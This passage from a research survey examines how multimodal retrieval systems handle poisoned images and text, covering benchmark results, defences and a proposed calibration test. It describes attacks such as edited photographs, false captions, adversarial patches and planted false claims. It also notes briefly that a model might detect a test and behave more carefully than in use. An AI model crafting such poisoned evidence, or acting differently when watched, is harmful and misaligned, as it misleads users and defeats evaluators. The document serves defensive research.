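A developer can also estimate reliability for a class of sources, such as council websites or anonymous uploads, by checking a sample of their images. If *k* of *n* images are faithful, a simple estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 86% for 18 out of 20. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) presents a more elaborate system that learns the reliability of an agent's advisers from verified outcomes. Each adviser starts at one half, which in that system means no information. But in the likelihood ratio above, an *r* of one half still gives an image some weight, because *r* is the chance that the image is faithful, and an unfaithful image may still show the right colour.

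An attacker can upload one false picture to a site whose other pictures are accurate, so a site's good average record doesn't protect against an attack on a specific question. The estimate of a source's reliability must also come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. The model that Yang and Yeung trained relied on the reliability figure stated in the source's own message rather than on a separate record of the source's accuracy, so an attacker could exploit it by writing a high number in a caption.

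Another approach is to estimate uncertainty from disagreement between sources. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a text system that scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports each possible answer and treats conflicts between passages as uncertainty. It then answers, explains the disagreement or abstains. On ambiguous questions, its rate of unsupported claims was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system, but it abstained more often (39.2% compared with 25.1%). The method compares retrieved answers only with each other, not with the model's own knowledge. It also doesn't detect copies, so if applied to images, it would count five copies of one false photograph as agreement.

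A good estimate of *r* is useful only if it influences the answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two small models how accurate the source of a suggested answer was. On questions with four options, if the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule gives a likelihood ratio of 3*r*/(1 − *r*). Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore have increased the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89. The actual increases were 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was zero.

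Larger models can do much better when they have all the numbers. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities before they were told to count each source once. For a smaller model, a developer can do the calculation in ordinary code and use the model only for its closed-book confidence and its reading of the image.

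## How well do existing systems choose between retrieved images and memory?

Several systems now judge retrieved evidence before deciding whether to use it, and the best of them reject false text fairly well. Their tests provide much less evidence about whether they can tell a true photograph from a false one, because most of the systems either never look at retrieved images or assume the images are genuine.

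### Choosing among three answers

The most direct test is QIMG-7, the benchmark by Eletter and colleagues. It contains 110 questions that need an answer of several sentences, such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?" Each question comes with five text passages and one image. The text is either clean or polluted, and the image is either clean or polluted in one of seven ways, which makes 16 conditions per question. The seven kinds of image pollution are:

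- a false caption on an unchanged picture
- a picture taken from a different question
- an edit that changes what the picture shows
- a false claim written across the picture
- a small patch designed to push an image encoder towards a wrong concept
- a blend with another picture
- the visual style of another picture applied to this one

To pollute the text, a language model rewrote each passage so that at least two of its facts were wrong.

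In every condition, the model under test writes three separate answers: one from memory, one from the text passages, and one from the text and the image together. A selector then picks one of them. Eletter and colleagues call this approach source-aware trust resolution. Their best version, the Field-Selector, works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question, the passages, the three answers, and the image's title, caption and source page.
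2. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious. It also rates the image, notes any conflicts, and proposes which answer to use.
3. If the text is conflicting, weak or suspicious, ordinary code returns the answer from memory, whatever the model proposed.
4. Otherwise, the code returns the text-only answer or the text-and-image answer if the model proposed one of them. For any other proposal, it returns the answer from memory.

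The image rating plays no direct part in this rule.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, ran the selector and scored the results against trusted evidence. A fully supported answer scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncertain one 0.25 and an unsupported one 0.

| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
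| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Image-blind text check | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

Using everything worked well with clean text but did much worse than memory with polluted text. The selector lost 2.7 points with clean text and gained 26.1 with polluted text. GPT-4o mini is an old model and graded its own answers, but six other models and a person who graded 96 of the answers also scored the selector above using everything.

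The selector returned the answer from memory in 98.9% of these cases, but the polluted text may have been unusually easy to spot. The language model rewrote each passage separately, so the five passages could contradict each other as well as the truth. An attacker who planted the same false claim in all five passages would leave fewer contradictions to notice.

Falling back on memory also works only when the memory is good. Answering from memory alone averaged 0.959 on the 50 questions from the LongFact dataset but only 0.634 on 20 requests for biographies.

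### A selector can also make things worse

With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as both the answering model and the selector, the method did slightly worse on average than using everything (0.501 against 0.505). The selector raised the score with clean text from 0.633 to 0.748 but lowered the score with polluted text from 0.376 to 0.255. Llama was evidently poor at recognising the polluted passages, and the method has no other protection against them.

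Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the opposite problem. Its selector raised the score with polluted text from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the score with clean text from 0.845 to 0.611. The two resulting scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the model answered from memory almost regardless of the evidence. This severe under-reliance is not visible in the average score, which rose from 0.566 to 0.609.

### The result depends on how much text is false

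The averages treat clean and polluted text as equally common. If a share *p* of cases has polluted text, a cautious method beats using everything only when *p* exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\text{loss on clean text}}{\text{loss on clean text} + \text{gain on polluted text}}$$

The Field-Selector with GPT-4o mini breaks even with using everything when about 9% of cases have polluted text, or 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.261). If only 1% did, using everything would score 0.904 and the selector 0.880. The break-even share is about 21% for the image-blind text check, 34% for memory alone, and 42% for the selector with Qwen.

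The 9% threshold is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the selector's loss on clean text runs from roughly zero to 5.5 points, which would put the threshold between zero and about 17%. The threshold also varies between datasets. On LongFact and the biographies, the selector did at least as well as using everything even with clean text, so it would be the better choice at any pollution rate. On the other two datasets, the thresholds are 23% and 25%, though each contributed only 20 questions.

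The selector also needs four model calls instead of one, and Eletter and colleagues estimate that it costs about twice as much. A developer whose collection is mostly accurate may therefore do better using everything for ordinary questions and keeping the selector for questions that an attacker has reason to target.

### What the benchmark shows about images

When the text was clean, polluting the images changed the average score by at most 2.6 points for the method that uses everything and for the three selection methods that read image captions. Polluting the text while keeping the image clean lowered the same methods' scores by 9.3 to 42.4 points.

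This doesn't show that models resist false images, because the passages already answered most of the questions and even clean images could add little. With clean text, the model scored 0.904 with a clean image and 0.920 with no image. Some of the polluted images also contained no false claim. Two of the researchers independently checked 56 of them, and one found a false fact in 73% and the other in 82%.

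The result is compatible with the high success rates Liang and colleagues found when an edited picture was the only evidence, because an image matters most when nothing else in the prompt answers the question.

One QIMG-7 question asked for a biography of William Post, but the retrieved passages were mostly about other things. The image contained a planted false claim that Post had invented the microwave oven and died at 85 in New York City. The model that used everything repeated both statements. The selector relied on memory instead and produced a different biography with a wrong birth date, but the automatic judge still gave it full marks.

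The selector never receives an image's pixels. If someone edited a photograph of the town hall but left its caption and source page alone, the selector's only sign of the edit would be that one of the three answers was "red". It would have to judge the picture from the accompanying text, which Edemacu and Shokri showed to be a useful target for attackers.

The selector hardly used the images. It chose the text-and-image answer in 6.0% of cases with clean text and in none with polluted text. When Eletter and colleagues removed the image rating from the selector's instructions, its score on LongFact with polluted text fell by 0.001, compared with 0.238 when they removed the text rating.

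This also explains why the image-blind text check did nearly as well as the selector. The check reads only the question and the passages, then uses the text-only answer if the passages seem trustworthy and the answer from memory if they don't. It averaged 0.800 against the selector's 0.816, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The check costs about a fifth as much as the selector.

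The selector's rule would work poorly for the question about the doors. Suppose a search returns a genuine photograph of red doors and five passages about the building's history that never mention their colour. If the selector rates the passages as weak, the code returns "green" from memory without considering the photograph. This protects the agent from forged photographs, but only because the rule ignores genuine ones too.

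### Using the picture to check the text

Two other methods start from the user's picture and retrieve text about its subject. They treat the picture as genuine and use it to judge the text.

*CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first has the model write out its own knowledge in the same form as a retrieved passage. The model then describes which visible features of the picture are relevant to each passage, including its own. Next, it summarises where the passages conflict and which details could resolve the conflict. If two passages name different mushrooms, for example, the shape of the stem may show which is right. Finally, the model answers with this summary in its prompt, while the system reduces the influence of sentences that have little to do with the question.

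The comparison with the picture helped moderately. On 10,000 questions from InfoSeek, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 41.4% with ordinary retrieval to 43.3%, and the full method reached 45.0%. Hong and colleagues also counted how often retrieval changed an answer for better or worse:

| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 16.82% | 10.53% |
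| CC-VQA | 18.63% | 7.69% |

The paper describes the denominators of these figures in two different ways, so the figures are better for comparing the two systems than as rates of over-reliance. Still, few papers report both the harm and the benefit of retrieval. Here the harm fell and the benefit rose, whereas a method that only made the model favor its own memory would have reduced both.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, choose evidence in two stages. The system first retrieves 64 passages and narrows them to five that are relevant but not repetitive. After the first, each new passage *t* is the one with the highest value of

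$$0.6 \times \text{rel}(t) - 0.4 \times \max_{u \in S} \text{sim}(t, u)$$

where rel(*t*) is the passage's relevance to the question and picture, *S* is the set already chosen, and sim is the similarity between two passages. The second term makes it harder for several copies of one report to fill the list.

The model then scores each of the five passages for relevance, specific detail and agreement with the picture, and answers from the best three. It estimates its confidence from how well the passages support the answer, whether they conflict, and how specific the answer is. If something is missing, it answers again from a different selection of the five and accepts the new answer only if its confidence rises.

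CLIMB scored 39.1% on InfoSeek, compared with 33.7% for the best earlier system in the comparison. But its confidence scores only weakly predicted accuracy. Answers scored below 0.70 were right 32.1% of the time, and answers scored 0.90 or higher were right 40.2% of the time. Gao and colleagues say the score is not a calibrated probability and use it only to compare one answer with the next. An agent that treated a score of 0.90 as a probability in the formula for deciding whether to act would be badly overconfident.

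CLIMB's confidence also measures support from the retrieved passages, and CLIMB doesn't compare them with a closed-book answer. A false passage could score highly if it is relevant, detailed and consistent with the picture. Both methods use the picture to help decide which text to believe, so neither checks the picture itself. If a photograph of the town hall had been edited to show red doors, the comparison would favour passages that said the doors were red.

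### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

A system can also measure how much an item changes the model's confidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEG-RAG*, define the value of a retrieved item *d*, which may be text or an image, as

$$\text{MEG}(d) = S(y \mid x, d) - S(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question and *y* the correct answer. *S* is the average log-probability that the model gives to the informative words of that answer, leaving out common ones such as "the". The second term uses no retrieved item, so it reflects what the model already knows. A positive value means that the item made the correct answer more likely, and a negative one means that it made it less likely.

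Wang and colleagues calculated this value for a large set of retrieved items. About twice as many clearly misled the model (12.9%) as clearly helped it (6.5%), and the other 80.6% made little difference.

The formula needs the correct answer, so a system can't use it on a new question. Wang and colleagues instead trained a reranker to predict whether an item would help. It improved on the standard reranker it was built from, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.96 to 73.75 on a fact-checking task.

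This method evaluates images and accounts for the model's memory, so it comes closer than the others to measuring what an agent needs. However, the reranker's only inputs are the question and the retrieved item. It can learn that blurred or irrelevant photographs tend not to help, but it may rate a clear photograph taken before its subject was repainted as highly as one taken yesterday.

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, estimate whether a finished answer is right. Their system, LeMUQ, takes the answer *r* that a model gave to question *q* with the user's image *I* and retrieved text *c*. It then calculates how probable each word of that answer would have been under four conditions:

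$$P(r \mid q, I, c), \quad P(r \mid q, c), \quad P(r \mid q, I), \quad P(r \mid q)$$

For example, if an answer is likely only when the retrieved text is present, it probably came from that text. A smaller language model, trained on right and wrong answers, combines the four sets of probabilities into one score.

Binz and colleagues evaluate each method by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. LeMUQ averaged 0.880, compared with 0.843 for a similar method that used only the first set of probabilities. However, leaving out any one of the four sets lowered LeMUQ's average by at most 0.007, so it is unclear how much each comparison contributes.

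The scores also depend on the model. A scorer trained on answers from Qwen3-VL-4B did worse than the simpler method when Binz and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a developer who changes models may need to train a new scorer. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. The agent would need a further correction to turn a score into a probability, and a low score wouldn't show whether the text, the image or the agent's memory was at fault.

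### Checking whether images agree

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (Hariharan, Xu and Yan, 2026) describes a system that identifies the object in a new picture by retrieving the most similar pictures from a labelled collection of about 130,000. It accepts the most common label if those pictures are similar enough and their labels mostly agree. If this evidence is weaker, it answers cautiously or abstains.

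On 5,000 test pictures, the system was 85.84% accurate when it could not abstain. When it could, it answered 89.04% of the time and got 88.88% of those answers right, so it withheld about 548 answers, of which roughly 335 would have been right and 213 wrong. By Chow's rule, withholding them was worthwhile only if abstaining is less than 39% as bad as a wrong answer.

The collection had trustworthy labels, and the system had no separate memory to compare with the retrieved pictures. Agreement among retrieved pictures would be weaker evidence on the web, where similar pictures may be copies.

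### Isolating items before combining answers

Other defences have the model answer separately from each item or small group of items. A false item can then affect only the answer that uses it, not how the model interprets the other items. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced a text-only version called RobustRAG, which combines the separate answers by using their shared keywords or by averaging their next-word probabilities. If an attacker controls only a few passages, most of the answers are unaffected, so it is possible to prove a limit on the damage.

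The same idea could work for photographs. If two genuine pictures show green doors and an edited one shows red, a vote favours green by two to one. But if the other two pictures show a different street, as in the three-image test by Liang and colleagues, they would provide no evidence about the doors, and red would win by one vote to none. Isolation needs other evidence that is both relevant and independent.

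Eletter and colleagues tried a simple version that compared the answers from memory, from text, and from text and image, and chose the one most similar to the others. It averaged 0.695, no better than using everything. Two of the three answers relied on the same passages, so when those passages were false, both answers could be wrong in the same way and one of them could be chosen over the answer from memory.

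IRAG (Luo, Feng, Gu and Xia, 2026) is a version for multimodal systems. Liang and colleagues describe it as isolating retrieved image-text entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. Vis-Poison is a different kind of attack because it uses no false text.

Changing how the system searches can also block false items, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. On 20 InfoSeek questions, *Poisoned-MRAG* tested a defence that matched images only with other images. The defence reduced the success rate of one version of the attack from 95% to 60%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 95% to 35%. Even if every prevented attack had produced a correct answer, the defence would improve overall accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about 63% of questions.

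### None of the systems checks where an image came from

The systems differ in what they measure, and few of their tests included an attacker:

| System | Retrieved evidence | What it measures | Tested against false or planted evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-Selector | Text and images | Apparent reliability of the text | Yes, but nobody designed the false items to fool the selector |
| CC-VQA | Text | Agreement between passages, memory and the user's picture | No |
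| CLIMB | Text | Relevance, detail and agreement with the user's picture | No |
| MEG-RAG | Text and images | Predicted usefulness for reaching the correct answer | No |
| LeMUQ | Text | Likelihood that the answer is right | No |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Images | Agreement among similar pictures | No |
| RobustRAG | Text | Agreement among separate answers | Designed for a limited number of corrupted passages |

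None of these systems reads a signed manifest, looks for a watermark or searches for earlier copies of an image. The Field-Selector receives the URL of an image's source page, which may hint at the image's origin, but nothing verifies that the image belongs to that source. Relevance and agreement help find evidence, but they are poor substitutes for the reliability *r* in the Bayesian calculation.

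## How could calibrated deference be tested?

Calibrated deference means following an image as often, and as confidently, as the image's reliability and the strength of the model's memory warrant. Many existing scores can't measure it because they count only one kind of error. A system that ignores every image has perfect resistance to poisoned ones, and a system that follows every image accepts every correction. This invented example compares four systems on questions where the image and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right:

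| System | Rejects wrong images | Accepts right images | Accuracy if half the images are wrong | Accuracy if 90% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every image | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Follows every image | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Follows half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges each image, with some mistakes | 80% | 85% | 82.5% | 80.5% |

Only the last system can tell right images from wrong ones, but it would score lower than the system that ignores images on a test where 90% of them are wrong.

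Real models show the same problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopt a suggested answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although the suggestion would have corrected a mistake on half of the questions. Opus 5 therefore looks much more robust when only users' suggestions are counted. Prompts that told models not to defer to users made them less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and credible sources.

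Scores based on how far accuracy falls can also mislead. In *VaccineRAG*, Sun, Wang and colleagues took 858 questions with helpful retrieved items and added up to five harmful ones. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL fell from 62.42 to 51.79 points out of 100. After one kind of training it fell from 59.86 to 58.86, and after another from 66.27 to 63.73. The model given the second kind of training scored higher than the model given the first at every level of contamination, even though its accuracy fell further.

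### The nearest existing tests

VLM-DeflectionBench measures both wrong answers and excessive caution. To build it, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues pooled about 45,900 items from six datasets (*Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They kept only questions that four open models all got wrong without retrieval, since a question that models can answer from memory doesn't test their use of evidence. They also removed questions that none of the four could answer even with the right evidence, and distractors that led any of them to the right answer. This left 2,775 items.

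Each model answers under four conditions:

- Parametric: no retrieved evidence
- Oracle: only evidence that supports the right answer
- Realistic: the right evidence mixed with distractors
- Adversarial: only distractors

GPT-4o then labels each answer as right, wrong or declined. These are some of the results, for models that companies have since replaced:

| Model | Right, parametric | Right, oracle | Declined, oracle | Right, realistic | Declined, adversarial |
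|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.7% | 73.1% | 14.3% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0% | 59.8% | 26.3% | 51.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 49.1% | 41.7% | 32.1% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2.5% | 42.6% | 47.1% | 23.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.2% | 61.0% | 5.1% | 45.2% | 13.7% |

Claude Opus 4 declined to answer most often when it had only distractors, but it also declined 41.7% of the questions for which it had the right evidence. Qwen rarely declined in either case. Stricter instructions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. The strictest prompt raised Mistral's rate of declining in the adversarial condition from 57.6% to 98.2%, but cut its accuracy in the realistic condition from 57.7% to 9.2%.

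The benchmark can't properly measure over-reliance, because its filter removes the questions models are likely to answer correctly from memory. Most of its evidence is also text. In a separate comparison, Moratelli and colleagues found 266 suitable items with the answer in a retrieved image. On these, Claude Opus 4 answered 35.3% correctly when the distractors were images and 28.9% when they were text. Keye-1.5-8B fell from 9.4% to 0.9%. The paper describes this as text overriding images, but Keye declined 82.8% of the questions with text distractors, so the text mostly stopped it from answering.

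Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, address a different problem, which is to predict whether a retriever will help a particular generator. They measure how the generator's score changes with only supportive evidence (*G*₊) and with only misleading evidence (*G*₋). If a share *ρ* of what a retriever returns is supportive, the predicted gain is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \rho\,G_{+} + (1-\rho)\,G_{-}$$

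For example, if supportive evidence adds 40 points and misleading evidence subtracts 10, a retriever that is right 70% of the time should add 25 points. On questions from the text dataset HotpotQA, this method correctly predicted whether retrieval was worthwhile in all 14 search set-ups. Its average error was 2.75 points of F1, which here measures word overlap with the right answer. It needed 96 generated answers, while testing each set-up directly on the same questions took 480 and had an average error of 9.59 points.

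Two labels were not enough for questions that require several linked facts. A passage that contained the answer raised one model's score by 50.95 points, while a passage that supplied only a linking fact raised it by 4.55, although both count as supportive. Distinguishing these two kinds of passage cut the average error from 8.30 to 2.81 points. A test of images should likewise treat old, mislabelled and edited photographs as separate categories.

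EviCast's question-answering tests used only text, and its scores combine questions the model could already answer with ones it couldn't. The average score can therefore rise even when the evidence changes many correct answers to wrong ones.

### A proposed protocol

A better test would measure how accurate the model's memory is, compare retrieved images with that memory, and check whether the model's trust follows their reliability. Nobody has run the test proposed here. It uses the colours of doors, but any visible fact with a short list of possible answers would do.

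The tester first asks each question 100 times with no evidence, at the settings the finished system will use. If the model answers "green" 80 times, its confidence in green is about 80%, give or take 8 points. Guo and colleagues used 200 to 500 samples per question for the same purpose.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less effort but is probably less informative. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that when parts of the reasoning behind Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were changed, the model's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 64–73% of cases. Training meant to improve calibration raised that share to 70–79%.

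The rate at which a model repeats an answer also needs the usual correction for overconfidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. For this correction, the tester groups questions by how often the model gives its most common answer, instead of by stated confidence.

Two controls are also necessary. One shows the model an irrelevant photograph, to measure how often its answer changes by chance. The other asks only what colour the doors in the picture are, to separate misreading from misplaced trust. Misreading is common. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers and found that most of the confident mistakes came from misperceiving the image, and the rest from prior assumptions overriding it.

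### Which images to include

The main test would combine four factors:

- Strength of the model's memory: weak, moderate or strong
- State of the image: current, stale, mislabelled or edited
- Credential: none, valid, or contradicted by a watermark
- Accompanying text: none, in agreement with the image, or in conflict with it

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3, or 108, combinations. Valid credentials have to be more common on faithful images than on unfaithful ones. If they were equally common on both, a sensible system would ignore them, and the test would wrongly penalise it. If 30% of faithful images and 3% of unfaithful ones have a valid credential, its presence multiplies the odds that an image is faithful by 10, which raises a reliability of 50% to 91%.

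The test must include some questions that only an image can answer. The tester can check this by giving the model all the captions and page text without the images, then removing any question it answers correctly more often than it did from memory.

The test also needs genuine images that correct the model's outdated knowledge, such as new photographs of buildings repainted after its training ended. These should include cases where the model is very confident in the old colour. Without such images, a developer could improve the results just by making the system trust retrieved images less.

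A model may also answer "red" because it is biased towards that answer. Basavaraj and Chandel dealt with a similar problem in a test of images against text by pairing items. In one item the image supported A and the text supported B, and in the other they were reversed. In 28–41% of the 816 pairs, depending on the model, the model gave the same answer both times, so it was following neither source consistently. A tester can do the same with the doors by pairing a building whose door is green in the model's memory and red in the photograph with one where the colours are reversed.

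Finally, the tests should include some attackers who know exactly how the defence works and can try many images against a copy of it. These attackers should try both to make the system accept a false photograph and to make it reject a true one, for instance by adding a harmless AI edit to the sky. The second goal is needed because a defence tested only against false photographs could pass by rejecting every photograph.

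### Does trust rise with reliability?

The central test tells the system that a source's images are right 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% of the time, and checks whether its answers change by the right amount. Experiments with text suggest that many models would fail. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models a suggested answer and stated how often its source was right. Every suggestion was wrong. The models followed these suggestions at the following rates on questions they had answered correctly without them:

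| Model | Source "right 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the source's stated accuracy, while Qwen hardly responded. These switching rates don't show which model trusted the source by the right amount, because the source described as 90% accurate was always wrong. The researchers also didn't report how often models switched to the same option without a suggestion, so the smallest rates may be noise.

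In the proposed test, the accuracy stated for each source is true. If the system sees each item separately, the tester can still use equal numbers of right and wrong images and weight the results afterwards. For a source that is 90% accurate, the wrong images would count for 10% of the total. For one that is 99% accurate, weighting avoids the need to collect 99 true photographs for every false one.

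The right response is usually not to follow a 90% source 90% of the time. It depends on the prior and on why images are wrong. If the model starts out 80% sure of green and misreads 2% of faithful pictures, the Bayesian calculation gives these probabilities for red after it sees a photograph of red doors:

| Stated reliability | Wrong images show a random colour | An attacker makes wrong images show red |
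|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 33% |
| 70% | 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 89% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |

The tester has to tell the system which column applies. In the attacker's column, a system that always gives its most likely answer should switch from green to red between 70% and 90%, though its confidence in red should rise more gradually.

A second version of the test lets the system learn a source's reliability from its track record. The sources should have invented names, because the reputation of real ones can distort the result. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models claims from 132 real news sites. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites at a rate close to chance, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability.

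A short record also leaves some doubt about a source's accuracy. Over 20 images, a source that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of a perfect record, but one that is right 90% of the time still has a 12% chance. The tester should therefore calculate the ideal answer from the record the system saw, not from the source's hidden accuracy.

### The measures

The two basic measures are the over-reliance rate *O* and the under-reliance rate *U*, each a share of the cases where that error is possible. The poison override rate in tests of edited photographs is a version of *O*, while the clean help rate measures successful corrections. In the invented example at the start, *O* and *U* add up to 100% for each of the three systems that don't judge images, and to 35% for the one that does. But a system that always declines to answer scores zero on both, so the tester also has to report how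 often each system declines.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts the *N* answers into groups by confidence and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, acc(*b*) the share of them that are right, and conf(*b*) their average confidence. If half the answers have 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 10 points.

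The tester should calculate expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each level of stated reliability, but never for the false images alone. A system that rightly trusts a source that is 90% reliable will be confident and wrong on many of the false images, so it would look overconfident on them even if it were perfectly calibrated. This also affects published figures, such as the ECEs of 16 to 30 points that Basavaraj and Chandel found under difficult conditions, because in some of those conditions every document was misleading.

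A low ECE isn't enough. A system that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to use. A risk-coverage curve tests this. The tester raises the confidence threshold *t* step by step and plots the error rate of the remaining answers against the share that remain:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(\text{conf} \geq t) \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{conf} \geq t)$$

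If the confidence scores are useful, risk falls as coverage falls. A single point on a risk-coverage curve can be misleading if it comes from only one kind of case. Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule that answers only when the model gives the same answer with and without the retrieved documents. When the documents were misleading, the rule raised InternVL3's accuracy from 54% to 82% while still answering 62% of the questions. But when the documents were right and the image was badly blurred, it discarded 54% of the answers and accuracy stayed at about 96–97%.

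The last measure is the average loss above the Bayesian ideal:

$$\text{Excess loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_i[L(a_i)] - \min_a \mathbb{E}_i[L(a)]\Big)$$

Here *a_i* is the system's action on item *i*, and the expectation uses the ideal probabilities for that item. Suppose red is 68% likely and green 32%, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of 0.2. The expected loss is then 0.32 for answering red, 0.68 for answering green and 0.2 for declining. Declining has the lowest expected loss, so its excess loss is 0, compared with 0.12 for red and 0.48 for green.

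Under this measure, a system that follows a source that is right 99% of the time has made the right choice, even if it happens to get one of the false images. Shapira and colleagues likewise argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time. The ideal also starts from the model's own corrected memory, so a model doesn't lose points for knowing little.

### Testing an agent

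A test for an agent has to include actions, such as choosing whether to order paint at once or phone the town hall first. It should include some orders where the call is worthwhile because the wrong paint would be wasted, and others where it isn't because the shop accepts returns.

The tester should measure how often the agent checks before acting in both situations, because an agent that always phones would do perfectly on the expensive orders but waste money on the returnable ones. The agent's tools should also include some useless checks, such as a second website with the same photograph, which shouldn't make the agent more confident.

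### How many items are needed?

To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the number of independent items has to be about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Measuring an over-reliance rate near 60% with a margin of 3 points takes 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0009, or about 1,025 items per cell. A cell is one combination of conditions that the tester wants to measure separately. The difference between two such cells would have a margin of about 4.2 points if they used different questions. Using the same questions in both usually makes the comparison more precise.

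Only questions that the model answers correctly from memory can measure over-reliance. If it knows about half the answers, the tester needs around 2,050 questions to get 1,025 usable ones, and the other half can measure under-reliance. Questions about the same photograph aren't independent, so the tester should calculate margins of error by resampling whole photographs, as Basavaraj and Chandel did.

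Testing all 108 combinations would require about 110,000 answers per model. That is feasible for small open models. Basavaraj and Chandel ran 145,701 queries on each of four such models, and the whole run took about 19 hours on one graphics card. Taking, editing and checking the photographs would be harder. A smaller study could test each factor separately and combine only those most likely to interact, such as memory strength and stated reliability.

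### What would count as failure?

The tester should set the limits before running the test. These are reasonable starting points, though the exact numbers are matters of judgement. A system fails if any of the following is true:

- Between stated reliabilities of 50% and 99%, its log-odds for the image's answer rise by less than half of the ideal amount, or by more than one and a half times that amount.
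- Its average loss is no lower than that of the best simple policy (always follow, always ignore or always decline) when 1%, 10% or 50% of images are wrong.
- Its ECE exceeds 5 points at any level of stated reliability.
- An attacker who knows the defence can raise either over-reliance or under-reliance by more than 10 points.

Both small models that Guo and colleagues tested would fail the first rule by a wide margin on the study's text task. Qwen's response to stated accuracy was 25% of the ideal, and Gemma's was 7%.

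The second rule is hard to meet when only 1% of images are wrong, because always following the images is then nearly ideal. That case still matters, because many real collections may be mostly accurate. A defence that makes answers worse on such collections needs a good reason, such as a few questions with very high stakes.

### Threats to validity

Test items can leak into training data. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about a quarter of VLM-DeflectionBench correctly with no retrieved evidence, which Moratelli and colleagues attribute to probable contamination. These models may also know more than the four open models used for filtering. The proposed test allows for models that already know the answers, because the tester measures memory first. It would be a problem if a model had learned which photographs are fake, so the edited images should stay private and change with each round.

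Using a model to grade answers can introduce more error than sampling does. GPT-4o agreed with a human rater on 92.6% of 400 answers from VLM-DeflectionBench. That is good agreement, but if most of the other 7.4% were errors in the same direction, they would shift the score by more than a 3-point margin. Questions about colour avoid this problem because a program can compare each answer with a fixed list.

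A model may also detect that it is being tested and examine the photographs more carefully than usual. A prompt that states a source's exact accuracy is an obvious clue. The tester can hide some items in ordinary tasks, such as ordering paint or updating a building's records, and compare the error rates with those from the explicit questions. If the agent makes many more mistakes in the ordinary tasks, those results better predict how it will behave in use.
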